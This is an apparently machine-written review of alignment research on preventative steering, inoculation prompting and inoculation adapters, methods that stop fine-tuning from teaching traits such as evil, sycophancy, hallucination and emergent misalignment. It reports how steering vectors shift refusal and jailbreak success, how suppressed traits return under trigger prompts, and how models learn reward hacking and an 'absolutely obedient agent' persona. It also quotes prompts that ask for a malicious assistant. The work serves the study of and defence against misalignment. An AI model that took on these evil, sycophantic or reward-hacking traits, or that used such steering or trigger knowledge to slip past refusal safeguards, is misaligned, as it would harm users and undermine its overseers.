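In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering more widely, in nine set-ups with models of up to 70 billion parameters from five families. In three set-ups, prompting could not reliably bring out the unwanted behaviour. One model had never learned the cipher it was supposed to write in, another refused to produce hate speech because of its safety training, and the third, which was supposed to flatter the user, was a base model that follows instructions poorly. Preventative steering performed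 well in two of these three, whereas inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. So preventative steering isn't limited to small models or to traits that a prompt can reliably produce. However, its results varied greatly between set-ups, and the researchers used a coefficient of 5 throughout, which may have been too weak for some models and too strong for others.

### Using one trait's vector against another

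A single vector that protected against several traits would be useful, because a developer may not know which trait a dataset will teach. Grant and colleagues tested this with evil and sycophancy and found that the protection between them is asymmetric.

On sycophancy data, the sycophancy vector reduced the trait score to 56.2 at a coefficient of 1.5. The evil vector left the score at 80.6 at the same coefficient and reduced it nearly as much as the sycophancy vector had only at a coefficient of 5. On evil data, the evil vector reduced the score to 44.5 at a coefficient of 1.5, but the sycophancy vector left it above 80 even at 5.

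The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in steering strength doesn't explain the asymmetry. It may come from how the researchers built the vectors. They contrasted evil answers with those of an ordinary helpful assistant, but contrasted sycophantic answers with those of a model told to do the opposite of flattery. The evil vector may therefore capture more of a general departure from the helpful assistant, which sycophancy partly shares, while the sycophancy vector may be narrower. Building both vectors against the same neutral prompt would test this.

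### The refusal audit

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes how readily a model refuses harmful requests, even when its ordinary scores look fine. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on sycophancy data and on hallucination data. For each combination of model and dataset, they steered one layer and increased the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

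Tang and colleagues used three safety tests. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and its attack success rate is the share that a classifier judges the model to have fulfilled. StrongREJECT scores how much real help a response gives with a harmful request. XSTest contains safe and unsafe prompts that resemble each other, and Tang and colleagues counted how often the models complied with the unsafe ones.

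The table shows the trait score at the highest coefficient and HarmBench attack success at both ends of the range. All figures are percentages. Without steering, trait scores were between 89 and 100.

| Training data | Model | Trait score at 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
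| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | about 20 | about 14 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Within each of the six series, MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Five of the series do little to confirm the 2025 result, because their trait scores were still about 60 or higher at the strongest setting, so most of the trait remained. In the sixth, sycophancy in Llama, steering removed most of the trait while MMLU held steady. This is the best evidence in the audit that preventative steering can preserve general knowledge.

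On hallucination data, steering changed refusal much more than the trait. Attack success fell by 39 to 85 points, and most of the fall had happened by a coefficient of 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96 in every model. StrongREJECT scores fell too. XSTest results were less favourable, because the share of unsafe prompts that the two Qwen models answered levelled off at about 25% to 30% in the smaller model and 37% to 43% in the larger. In Llama, attack success reached a minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and rose at higher coefficients.

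Tang and colleagues ran the safety tests only on fine-tuned models, so these falls don't show that steering makes a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Qwen's 4.4% could be a return to its original level or a drop below it. Without steering, attack success was far higher after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data, for instance 61% compared with 8% in Llama. A model that learns to make up an answer to every question may also learn not to refuse. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracts this damage.

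On sycophancy data, the tests disagreed about the direction of the change:

- In Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench and StrongREJECT both fell, the latter from 17% to 5%, while XSTest compliance rose slightly.
- In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench ended where it began and StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

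Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Tang and colleagues report a 46% relative increase in the HarmBench requests that Llama fulfilled. The percentages in the audit fit a set of 159 requests, which would mean the model fulfilled 19 instead of 13. The standard error on that difference is about 3.4 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself. The fall on XSTest is about four of its 200 unsafe prompts. The rise in the larger Qwen model is harder to dismiss, because the model answered about 34 more unsafe prompts, a difference of more than three standard errors. A developer who had checked only HarmBench would have missed this rise.

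### Why a trait vector might change refusal

Li and colleagues found a likely reason in their study of inference-time steering. A model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its activations, r̂, which researchers estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Steering with a trait vector v that points partly against r̂ will make the model less likely to refuse, whatever trait v was made for.

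To test this, they measured how attack success changed with each vector's coefficient and compared that change with the cosine between v and r̂. They used a simple jailbreak that makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence. In five of the six models, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors, but the smallest model showed no such relationship. Sycophancy vectors pointed against refusal and made the models easier to attack.

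They then removed the overlapping part from each vector before steering:

v → v − ⟨v, r̂⟩·r̂

This typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore predicts the effect well but causes only a small part of it, at least when researchers describe refusal with a single direction. Li and colleagues note that refusal may involve several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

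The same overlap could explain the audit's results. If a vector that points against refusal is added during training, weights that learn to counteract it will also make the model refuse more. The hallucination vector may point this way, because the answers at its opposite end are often admissions of ignorance that resemble refusals, such as saying that no information is available about an invented person. Tang and colleagues suspect that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, but they did not measure the cosine similarity between those vectors and the refusal direction. They also did not train with a random vector, which would test whether adding any vector causes some of the change.

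If this explanation is right, models with low attack success may also refuse harmless requests, and the audit would not detect this. Li and colleagues found that a vector aligned with refusal made models refuse harmless requests much more often. XSTest includes safe prompts to test for this problem, but Tang and colleagues report compliance only on the unsafe ones. Refusing 95% of harmful requests is less impressive if the model also refuses many ordinary ones, and MMLU and the coherence score might not reveal those refusals.

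### Why the audit cannot rank the two methods

Tang and colleagues also tried inference-time steering, which seemed to work much better. At the highest coefficient, subtracting the vector brought the trait score below 6 in every model. Coherence stayed above 89 in five of the six cases but fell to 40 for hallucination in Llama. Preventative steering at the same coefficient left trait scores between 27.9 and 94.6.

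However, the inference-time tests steered the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones, so there was far less of the trait to remove. Tang and colleagues chose this design to separate the vector's effect from the effects of fine-tuning. Subtracting a little sycophancy from a model that has little of it doesn't show that the same subtraction would work on a model fine-tuned to be sycophantic.

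The audit also has no MMLU or refusal scores for inference-time steering, so the two methods can't be compared on side effects either. Each data point comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. This is a bigger problem for the small MMLU changes, which could be ordinary variation between runs, than for the large falls in attack success.

Tang and colleagues could fix most of this by adding one condition, in which they subtract the vector from the models they already fine-tuned without steering and run the full set of tests. Both methods would then start from the same trait score, and the experiment would need no further training.

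### Steering one layer or every layer

The 2025 experiments and later ones gave conflicting results on whether preventative steering can stop hallucination. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi returned the hallucination score to its original level in Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 1.25. In the same model, Tang and colleagues still measured a score of 77.3 at a coefficient of 3, and Grant and colleagues measured 86.0 at a coefficient of 9. Chen and Arditi added a vector at every layer, whereas the two later teams steered one layer.

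The all-layer dose could easily be larger despite the smaller coefficient, because each addition stays in the residual stream. Suppose that the trait vectors all point the same way, that their length grows in proportion to depth, and that the layers pass the additions along unchanged. By layer 20, a coefficient of 1.25 has then added

1.25 · (1 + 2 + … + 20)/20 · v₂₀ ≈ 13·v₂₀

This is more than either one-layer experiment added. The real figure will differ because none of the three assumptions is exactly true, but this rough estimate shows that a coefficient of 1.25 does not necessarily mean mild steering.

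Steering every layer also affects more of the network. A vector added at layer 20 doesn't change activations in earlier layers, but fine-tuning changes the weights there too, and those weights may encode the trait in a form that the layer 20 vector doesn't match. Steering every layer uses a different vector at each depth, which might leave fewer ways for the model to learn the trait in an unmatched form.

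Another result is consistent with an advantage for steering every layer. Grant and colleagues built vectors from the change in activations that an evil inoculation prompt causes, and added them at all 28 layers during training. With a coefficient of 1, the evil score was 13.0, compared with 63.3 for the ordinary evil vector at one layer with the same coefficient. But the vectors differed as well as the number of layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering every layer.

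The training data could also explain the disagreement. The fact study used true statements that encourage hallucination only indirectly, while the later experiments used made-up answers. A general tendency to make things up would help a model fit the second kind of data much more than the first. Details of the fine-tuning evidently matter too, because the two one-layer studies got different results for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B even though both steered layer 20. Grant and colleagues reached 37.1 with a coefficient of 2, while Tang and colleagues reached only 59.8 with a coefficient of 3.

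None of these three studies trained the same model with both designs using the same data and trait vectors, so their results don't test the layer explanation. A good test would include a third version that adds, at each layer, only the difference between that layer's vector and the previous layer's. This would steer every layer without multiplying the total strength, and so would show whether coverage or strength makes the difference.

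The number of layers steered could also affect how much inference-time steering reduces capability. Chen and Arditi subtracted the hallucination vector at every layer, which tended to break the model, while Tang and colleagues' one-layer subtraction mostly left the text coherent. If steering every layer strengthens preventative steering but makes subtraction more destructive, the 2025 comparison's all-layer design favored the preventative method. A fairer comparison would let each method use the layers where it works best. Steering every layer may not always be best even for preventative steering, since training collapsed when Chen, Vyas and colleagues added their mathematics vectors at every layer.

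## What steering during training costs the lessons it should leave intact

Stronger steering usually removes more of the unwanted trait, however many layers a developer steers, but it may also block more of what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. MMLU can't detect that loss because it tests knowledge the model had before fine-tuning. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, for example, accuracy on new facts fell from 93% to 79% while MMLU scores held steady.

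### Evil answers in capital letters

In the capital-letters test by Grant and colleagues, every training answer trains the model both to be evil and to write in capitals, a harmless habit. A program can measure the habit without a judge model by calculating the share of letters in the model's answers that are upper case. In ordinary prose, that share is about 2% or 3%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this data with coefficients from 0.5 to 9. On the questions they used to choose a setting, a coefficient of 2 lowered the evil score to 37.5 but also lowered the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. The table shows results for the whole range on a separate set of questions.

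| Coefficient | Evil | Capital letters | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 79.8 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% | 85.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

Mild steering was quite selective. At a coefficient of 1, it removed about a third of the evil and lowered capitalisation by only 2 points. At 1.5, it removed half the evil but lowered capitalisation by 18 points. Beyond that, capitalisation fell faster than evil. At 3, the evil vector had removed nearly 90% of the capitalisation but only 80% of the evil.

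Coherence rose as the model learned less, probably because its writing stayed closer to the original model's. A developer who checked only the evil score and coherence would choose a coefficient of 6 or 9 and not notice that the model had learned almost nothing.

Capital letters may be an unusually hard case. The habit appears in every word of every answer, and the vector is present at every token, so a model can easily learn the two together. A fact about one event appears in only a few examples. This difference could explain why the model in the fact study kept 73 of the 87 points of accuracy that fine-tuning had added, even at full suppression, although the studies also differed in their traits, data and number of steered layers.

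The loss of lessons that should stay intact also varies between traits and models. Grant and colleagues repeated the test with other traits and models. They chose a strength for inoculation prompting, then the steering coefficient that gave the closest level of capitalisation. Each cell gives the trait score, then the share of capitals.

| Model and trait | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
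|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 93.2, 98.5% | 32.5, 57.9% | 32.7, 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 98.0, 99% | 38.9, 36% | 28.7, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.8, 99% | 96.0, 65% | 61.5, 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 91.1, 100% | 42.0, 98% | 8.7, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 94.1, 100% | 67.6, 93% | 69.8, 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 93.4, 100% | 49.1, 97% | 2.5, 83% |

In Qwen3-4B, steering reduced the evil trait by more than half and hardly affected capitalisation. The worst result was for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering removed a third of the model's capitalisation but lowered the trait by only 4 points. So a vector can affect learning even when it fails to suppress the trait.

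Steering preserved the wanted trait in one pair of harmless styles but not in another. When capitals were the unwanted trait and answering in Spanish was the wanted one, a coefficient of 1 reduced the capitals score to 0.3 and left Spanish at 95.1. When pirate speech was the unwanted trait and capitals were the wanted one, a coefficient of 1.5 eliminated pirate speech but also cut capitals from 86% to 2%. A developer who can remove one trait without losing another can't assume the same will be true of a different pair.

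It isn't clear why the capitals disappear. Perhaps the model learns to write them only in combination with the vector, and so stops when the developer removes it. Switching the vector back on in the trained model would test this. Or any large disturbance may hinder learning, and training on the same data with a random vector would show how much. Grant and colleagues found that a random vector barely reduces evil, but we can't infer its effect on capitals from that.

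### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, the other method in the table, uses words instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues add a short instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then test the model without it. The model can fit the bad answers by following the instruction, so training pushes it less toward being bad in general. Anthropic has described preventative steering as a variant of this method.

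Before training, Grant and colleagues' evil prompts lowered the loss on evil text from 3.703 to 3.358, but their evil vector raised it at the strength they normally used. The usual explanation therefore fits prompting better than steering.

Inoculation with a prompt has no coefficient to adjust, but a developer can weaken it by drawing at random from several prompts. After training on the ordinary evil data, Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score of 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three prompts and 75.7 with ten. On the capitalised data, the single prompt almost completely prevented the evil behaviour, but capitals fell to 2.4%, so strong inoculation also blocks learning that the developer wants.

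At milder strengths in this model, steering lowered evil more than prompting did for a similar level of capitalisation. When about 80% of capitals were retained, the evil score was 45.7 with steering and 61.5 with five prompts. When about 97% were retained, the scores were 61.1 and 81.4. But in Llama, a single prompt lowered evil to 2.5 and kept 83% of the capitals. Of the steering coefficients Grant and colleagues tried there, the one in the table came closest to that level of capitalisation, and it left evil at 49.1. So neither method is consistently more selective, and most of these results come from single training runs.

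Details of the fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Tan and colleagues trained models on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." The models learned the capitals but not the Spanish. Grant and colleagues tried the same prompt on answers translated into Spanish. With their usual training, which also scored the model on predicting the prompt, the model kept only 35% of the capitalisation. It kept 92% when they scored it on the answers alone, and 98% with Tan and colleagues' full recipe. That recipe uses a smaller adapter, a higher learning rate and one pass through the data.

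The source of the answers mattered too. When the model had written the Spanish answers itself, Grant and colleagues' usual training preserved only 3% of the capitalisation, and even the full recipe preserved only 58%. The evil data also came from the model being trained, so Grant and colleagues' main test may exaggerate how much inoculation prompting blocks wanted learning. They didn't vary the recipe as widely for steering, and steering's losses could be just as sensitive to it.

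A developer can also reduce the loss by leaving the inoculation prompt off some examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) consider datasets in which most answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, but a few show only the wanted one. They identify a small set of these clean examples, 5% of the data in their main experiments, and repeat it until it makes up a quarter of the training data. They give the clean examples varied ordinary prompts and use the inoculation prompt for all the others.

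Across six combinations of model and traits, this method kept more of the wanted behaviour on average than inoculating every example did, and the unwanted trait appeared less often in all six. Repeating the clean examples accounts for part of the gain. But the results were worse when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated those examples just as often with the inoculation prompt on all of them, so the choice of prompt also matters.

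Putting a clean answer under the inoculation prompt does little harm, but if a bad answer ends up in the clean set, the model sees the bad trait under an ordinary prompt and learns to show it there. A developer should therefore keep doubtful examples out of the clean set, even if that makes the set very small.

The same idea could be applied with a steering vector instead of words. A developer could switch the vector off for the clean examples and on for the rest, so the model would practise the wanted behaviour directly without the vector. If the capitals disappear because the model only learned to write them while steered, this should bring many of them back.

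### Putting the trait in a removable adapter

A developer can also put the bad trait in a small set of extra weights, switch them on during training and remove them afterwards. Zhou, Lu and colleagues did this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), two years before Anthropic published preventative steering. They called the extra weights "security vectors", but these are LoRA adapters rather than directions in the residual stream.

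They first trained the adapter on 100 very harmful conversations while the model's weights stayed frozen. They then alternated between the two, updating the adapter several times for each model update, so that the adapter would still produce harmful answers as the model changed. For the real fine-tuning, they froze the adapter, left it switched on and trained only the model. With the adapter on, the harmful answers were already easy to predict, so they produced only small errors and small updates.

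Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a new task, which was to memorise invented profiles of 100 people and recite them in a fixed format. The training data was either the profiles alone or the profiles mixed with 1,000 harmful examples. The harmful rate below is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge gave the worst possible rating.

| Training data | Adapter | Harmful rate | MMLU | GSM8K | Profiles recalled |
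|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 45.8 | 22.2 | 0% |
| Profiles | No | 4% | 45.5 | 23.3 | 100% |
| Profiles | Yes | 0% | 45.9 | 22.4 | 100% |
| Profiles and harmful examples | No | 54% | 46.0 | 19.0 | 97% |
| Profiles and harmful examples | Yes | 0% | 45.9 | 19.9 | 100% |

The adapter kept the model safe with no visible loss of performance on the new task. MMLU scores barely changed in any row, even for the model that had become harmful, which illustrates how little they reflect the effects of fine-tuning. GSM8K scores fell with and without the adapter, so the adapter probably didn't cause the drop.

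This test was easier than the one with capitalised data. The profiles and the harmful answers were separate examples, so the adapter could neutralise one kind without affecting the other. Zhou and colleagues tested recall of the same profiles they had trained on, where nearly every model scored 100%, and they trained for longer when the adapter was on. These conditions could easily hide a partial loss of learning.

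In a smaller experiment, the adapter let the model learn one thing from a set of examples without learning another. The examples were ten conversations in which the model was told that it was "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. After ordinary fine-tuning on them, 60% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the worst rating. With the adapter on during training, the model still learned to call itself AOA but refused the harmful requests.

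The protection depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. An adapter made at one learning rate worked less well when the later fine-tuning used a rate five times as high. A new adapter made at the higher rate restored most of the protection.

The inoculation adapters that Riché and colleagues introduced in June 2026 have nearly the same design. They train one adapter on data that show only the bad trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. They deploy only the second. The first adapter's training data can come from an unrelated source. An adapter trained on data made from the same questions as the fine-tuning data worked no better.

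An adapter can respond to the text in a way that a steering vector can't. Steering adds the same c·v at every token, whereas an adapter with matrices A and B adds

B·A·x

which changes with the activation x. One variant adds a gate, a small trained component that turns each part of the frozen adapter up or down for each token:

B·(g(x) ⊙ A·x)

Each entry of g(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. Where the bad trait doesn't help predict the text, the gate can close and let the second adapter learn without interference. A variant called the complementary gate also multiplies the second adapter's contribution by 1 − g(x), so that one adapter is scaled down as the other is scaled up.

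### Where steering falls in nine comparisons

Riché and colleagues compared these adapters with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and two other methods in nine set-ups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one set-up, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports that they had translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment.

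To average over such different traits, they rescaled each one. Let W be the score for the wanted trait and U the score for the unwanted trait. Then

retention = (W − W₀) / (W_clean − W₀)

leakage = (U − U₀) / (U_plain − U₀)

The subscript 0 marks the original model, "clean" a model trained on data without the bad trait, and "plain" a model trained on the mixed data with no protection. Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1. When a method had several versions, the one with the largest value of retention minus leakage was used. Plain fine-tuning scores about 0 on this measure because it retains everything and lets everything leak. Not fine-tuning at all also scores 0.

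We can apply the same formula to the capital-letters test if we assume that the original model writes 2.4% capitals and that clean training would have taught it to write as many capitals as plain training did. Steering then scores 0.32 at a coefficient of 1 or 1.5, 0.23 at 2, and −0.10 at 3, so by this measure a coefficient of 3 is worse than not fine-tuning the model. However, the formula weights both traits equally, and many developers would give up a good deal of useful learning to avoid an evil model.

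On average over the nine set-ups, no other established method beat preventative steering or inoculation prompting on both retention and leakage at once. The adapters did somewhat better:

- The plain adapter suppressed the bad trait strongly but retained less of the wanted one than steering or inoculation prompting.
- The gated adapter retained about as much as steering and suppressed the bad trait more.
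- The complementary gate suppressed the bad trait about as well as steering and retained about as much as plain fine-tuning.

On average, concept ablation fine-tuning did worse, as did penalising the model for drifting from its original answers on neutral text.

These rankings are tentative because results varied widely across the set-ups, and with only nine of them the confidence intervals are too wide to say how much better the adapters are. Riché and colleagues gave the older methods an advantage in the four set-ups with emergent misalignment, where they kept the best of three versions each of steering and inoculation prompting but trained only one plain adapter. However, they used a single steering coefficient, 5, which they chose because it worked better than 1, the only other value they tried. In Grant and colleagues' capital-letters test, 5 is well inside the range where Qwen2.5-7B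 hardly learned the habit, so tuning the coefficient for each model might have retained more. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different vectors.

The most demanding set-up taught a new skill. Llama-3.1-70B trained on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its place in the word, so it never saw an ordinary French word in training. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. With any of the three adapters, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Steering also worked well here, but it failed against sycophancy in the base model, where only the adapters had some success.

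A control experiment by Riché and colleagues may help explain why wanted learning suffers. They replaced the inoculation adapter with one trained on an unrelated trait. The unrelated adapter somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, whereas a random adapter of the same size did almost nothing. They suspect that some of what the model learned depended on the unrelated adapter being present. If the same happens with steering vectors, some loss of wanted learning may be hard to avoid with any method that removes something after training.

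### Arithmetic, lies and languages

In 2026, another group of researchers directly compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, this time with mathematics as the skill the model should learn. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it and works through the solution. This training can also teach the model to agree with whatever the user proposes. The researchers measured this sycophancy on problems where the user's answer is wrong, and mathematical ability on problems with no proposed answer.

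Steering left the model less sycophantic than inoculation prompting did, and it did not reduce mathematical ability. This is better evidence about useful learning than the test with capital letters, because the model had to learn a method and apply it to new problems. But the result may not hold for other vectors. This steering vector came from prompts about the same kind of problem, and a vector from more general prompts about sycophancy suppressed the trait less than inoculation prompting did. The task was also narrow, and the model was very small.

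The same researchers tested emergent misalignment in two larger models. They trained Qwen3-32B on 6,000 trivia questions with obviously wrong answers, and Mistral-Small-24B on about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Both methods reduced misaligned answers to zero. Neither dataset teaches a skill worth keeping, so these results only show how well the methods suppress misalignment.

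The results are weak even as evidence of suppression. Without protection, only 2.6% of the first model's answers and 1.4% of the second's were misaligned, and the test had just eight questions. A critic pointed out that asking each question many times doesn't make up for having so few. The second model's 1.4% could come entirely from one question that drew misaligned answers 11% of the time, and the whole effect would then depend on that question. The critic added that in the original work on emergent misalignment, the rate was about two-thirds lower on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. Riché and colleagues used that larger set.

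The language experiments had much bigger effects. The researchers trained Mistral-Small-24B on GSM8K problems, with half the solutions in Spanish and half in French, while steering it with a Spanish vector. The model then answered mostly in French, and used less Spanish than under the best of six versions of inoculation prompting. A method that blocked all learning would presumably have left the model answering in English, so steering was selective here. But each example was in only one language, which makes the two habits easier to separate than when every answer contains both.

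Vectors also allow combinations that are hard to express in a prompt. When the training data mixed Spanish, French and German, steering with the sum of the Spanish and French vectors produced a model that answered almost entirely in German. Adding the Spanish vector and subtracting a tenth of the German one suppressed Spanish and brought French and German to nearly equal shares. Prompts that told the model not to use a language did not work this way. These results measure only the language of the answers, not whether the solutions were correct.

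The researchers concluded that steering matched or beat inoculation prompting in their tests. They acknowledged that inoculation prompting might work better for training the largest models, possibly because it interferes less with gains in capability. Their experiments can't rule this out, and Grant and colleagues' results for Llama give some reason to take it seriously.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

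Riché and colleagues found that an unwanted trait that seems to be gone after inoculation prompting can return under prompts that nobody would expect to cause it. Some of these prompts had the same structure as the inoculation prompt or shared a keyword with it. Others stated its opposite, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Models trained with the plain adapter showed no new triggers like these in the three main set-ups, while the complementary gate left some clearly visible ones. Prompts that openly asked for the trait could produce it after any of these methods.

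Inoculation prompting can be made less vulnerable by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this, the trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced. With half of them replaced, about half of the effect remained.

Preventative steering can also leave behind a trait that certain prompts trigger. The evil that remained in Grant and colleagues' steered model appeared mainly under the system prompt used in training. When steering was compared directly with inoculation prompting, using the inoculation prompt at test time usually drew less of the trait from steered models than from inoculated ones, though the two were about equal after training on reward hacks. This test favours steering somewhat, because the steered models had never seen that prompt. The equivalent test for them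 is to add the steering vector back. The difference still matters in practice, because a user can type a prompt but normally can't access a deployed model's activations.

Inoculation prompting has its own practical advantages. It needs no access to activations, so a customer can use it through an ordinary fine-tuning service. It also doesn't use the model's internals in training, which makes them more trustworthy as an independent check on what the model has learned. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. No comparable result seems to have appeared for preventative steering.

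## Steering during reinforcement learning

The published tests of preventative steering use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict existing text. The trait vector can't change that text, so the more of the trait it supplies, the less the weights need to learn. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and the reward determines which of that text is reinforced. Adding a trait vector therefore changes the training text. If answers that show the trait earn more reward, steering could teach the model the trait it was meant to prevent.

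Most of the relevant experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem, known as rollouts, and each gets a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer's advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

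### Writing with the vector and learning without it

In reinforcement learning, the developer can switch the vector on or off while the model writes, and separately while training updates the weights. The earlier one-number illustration, in which the weights supply an amount w of the trait and the vector adds c, shows why both choices matter. Suppose for now that the model learns to imitate everything it writes. With the vector on, it writes text with w + c of the trait. If the vector is then off during the update, the weights have to learn to supply all of w + c.

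| Vector while writing | Vector during the update | Trait in the weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | w |
| On | Off | w + c |
| Off | On | w − c |
| On | On | w |

Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle many times, so an unwanted shift could keep growing.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested what happens when an unsteered model learns from text written by a steered copy. They wanted to explain subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In their main set-up, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt such as "You love cats." It wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the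 prompt, then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

The prompt shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

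They then replaced the prompt with a steering vector. The unsteered student learned the vector in every case, even when the vector was random. Its behaviour changed only if the vector could also change the original model's behaviour at inference.

These results confirm the w + c case, at least in direction, but the effect depends on the training method. It was weaker and less consistent when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. The cat preference didn't transfer with plain gradient descent, which lets a few parameters with very large gradients dominate the update. It transferred only with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately. Since LoRA and Adam are both common in fine-tuning, many developers would meet the conditions for transfer.

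The student in this experiment learned from everything the teacher wrote, whereas GRPO makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so when all the answers share a feature, the good answers reinforce it about as much as the bad ones suppress it. If a developer steers every rollout equally and the trait doesn't affect the reward, training should therefore put little of the trait into the weights. Training will teach the trait if answers that show more of it also get higher rewards.

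### Rewarding the model for steered answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use this effect deliberately. Their method, Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, trains a behaviour that the developer wants into the weights:

1. The model answers some sample questions, and a stronger model rewrites each answer in two opposite ways, for instance for an expert and for a beginner. The average difference in activations over 200 such pairs gives the steering vector.
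2. For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers at different steering coefficients, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
3. Each answer earns r₀ + α·β, where r₀ is the reward for correctness, β is the coefficient used for that answer, and α sets how much the behaviour counts.
4. GRPO updates the model without the vector, so the weights have to reproduce the best steered answers unaided.

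The second part of the reward depends only on the coefficient, so no judge has to read the answers. Suppose α is 1, a correct answer earns 1, and all five answers are correct. From least to most steered, their advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and the model learns to write more like the most strongly steered answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage falls to −1.72 and the answer steered at 0.15 has the highest advantage, 1.20, so the reward for correctness limits how far the model follows the vector.

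Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, training it to explain its answers at either an expert or an elementary level. Each cell below gives the expertise level assigned by a judge model, then the percentage of correct answers. Higher levels are better in the expert columns, and lower levels are better in the elementary columns.

| Method | Expert, MMLU-Pro | Expert, MATH | Elementary, MMLU-Pro | Elementary, MATH |
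|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3, 44.0 | 26.5, 75.1 | 26.3, 44.0 | 26.5, 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0, 66.3 | 43.1, 74.0 | 21.4, 64.9 | 22.4, 73.9 |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 29.1, 71.6 | 38.1, 75.2 | 28.0, 67.5 | 24.8, 77.0 |
| GRPO with a judge's reward for style | 30.6, 63.5 | 27.0, 75.2 | 25.8, 60.1 | 24.3, 73.7 |
| GRPO with a style prompt during writing only | 30.5, 59.2 | 39.8, 75.3 | 26.1, 52.9 | 20.1, 76.4 |
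| Vector-Steered Policy Optimization | 64.3, 75.4 | 46.1, 83.6 | 12.4, 73.7 | 19.9, 84.5 |

Vector steering gave the best result in every column and also beat two self-distillation methods not shown in the table. The style prompt is the closest comparison because it is also present while the model writes and absent during the update. The prompt changed the style much less than vector steering did on MMLU-Pro, but about as much for elementary answers on MATH.

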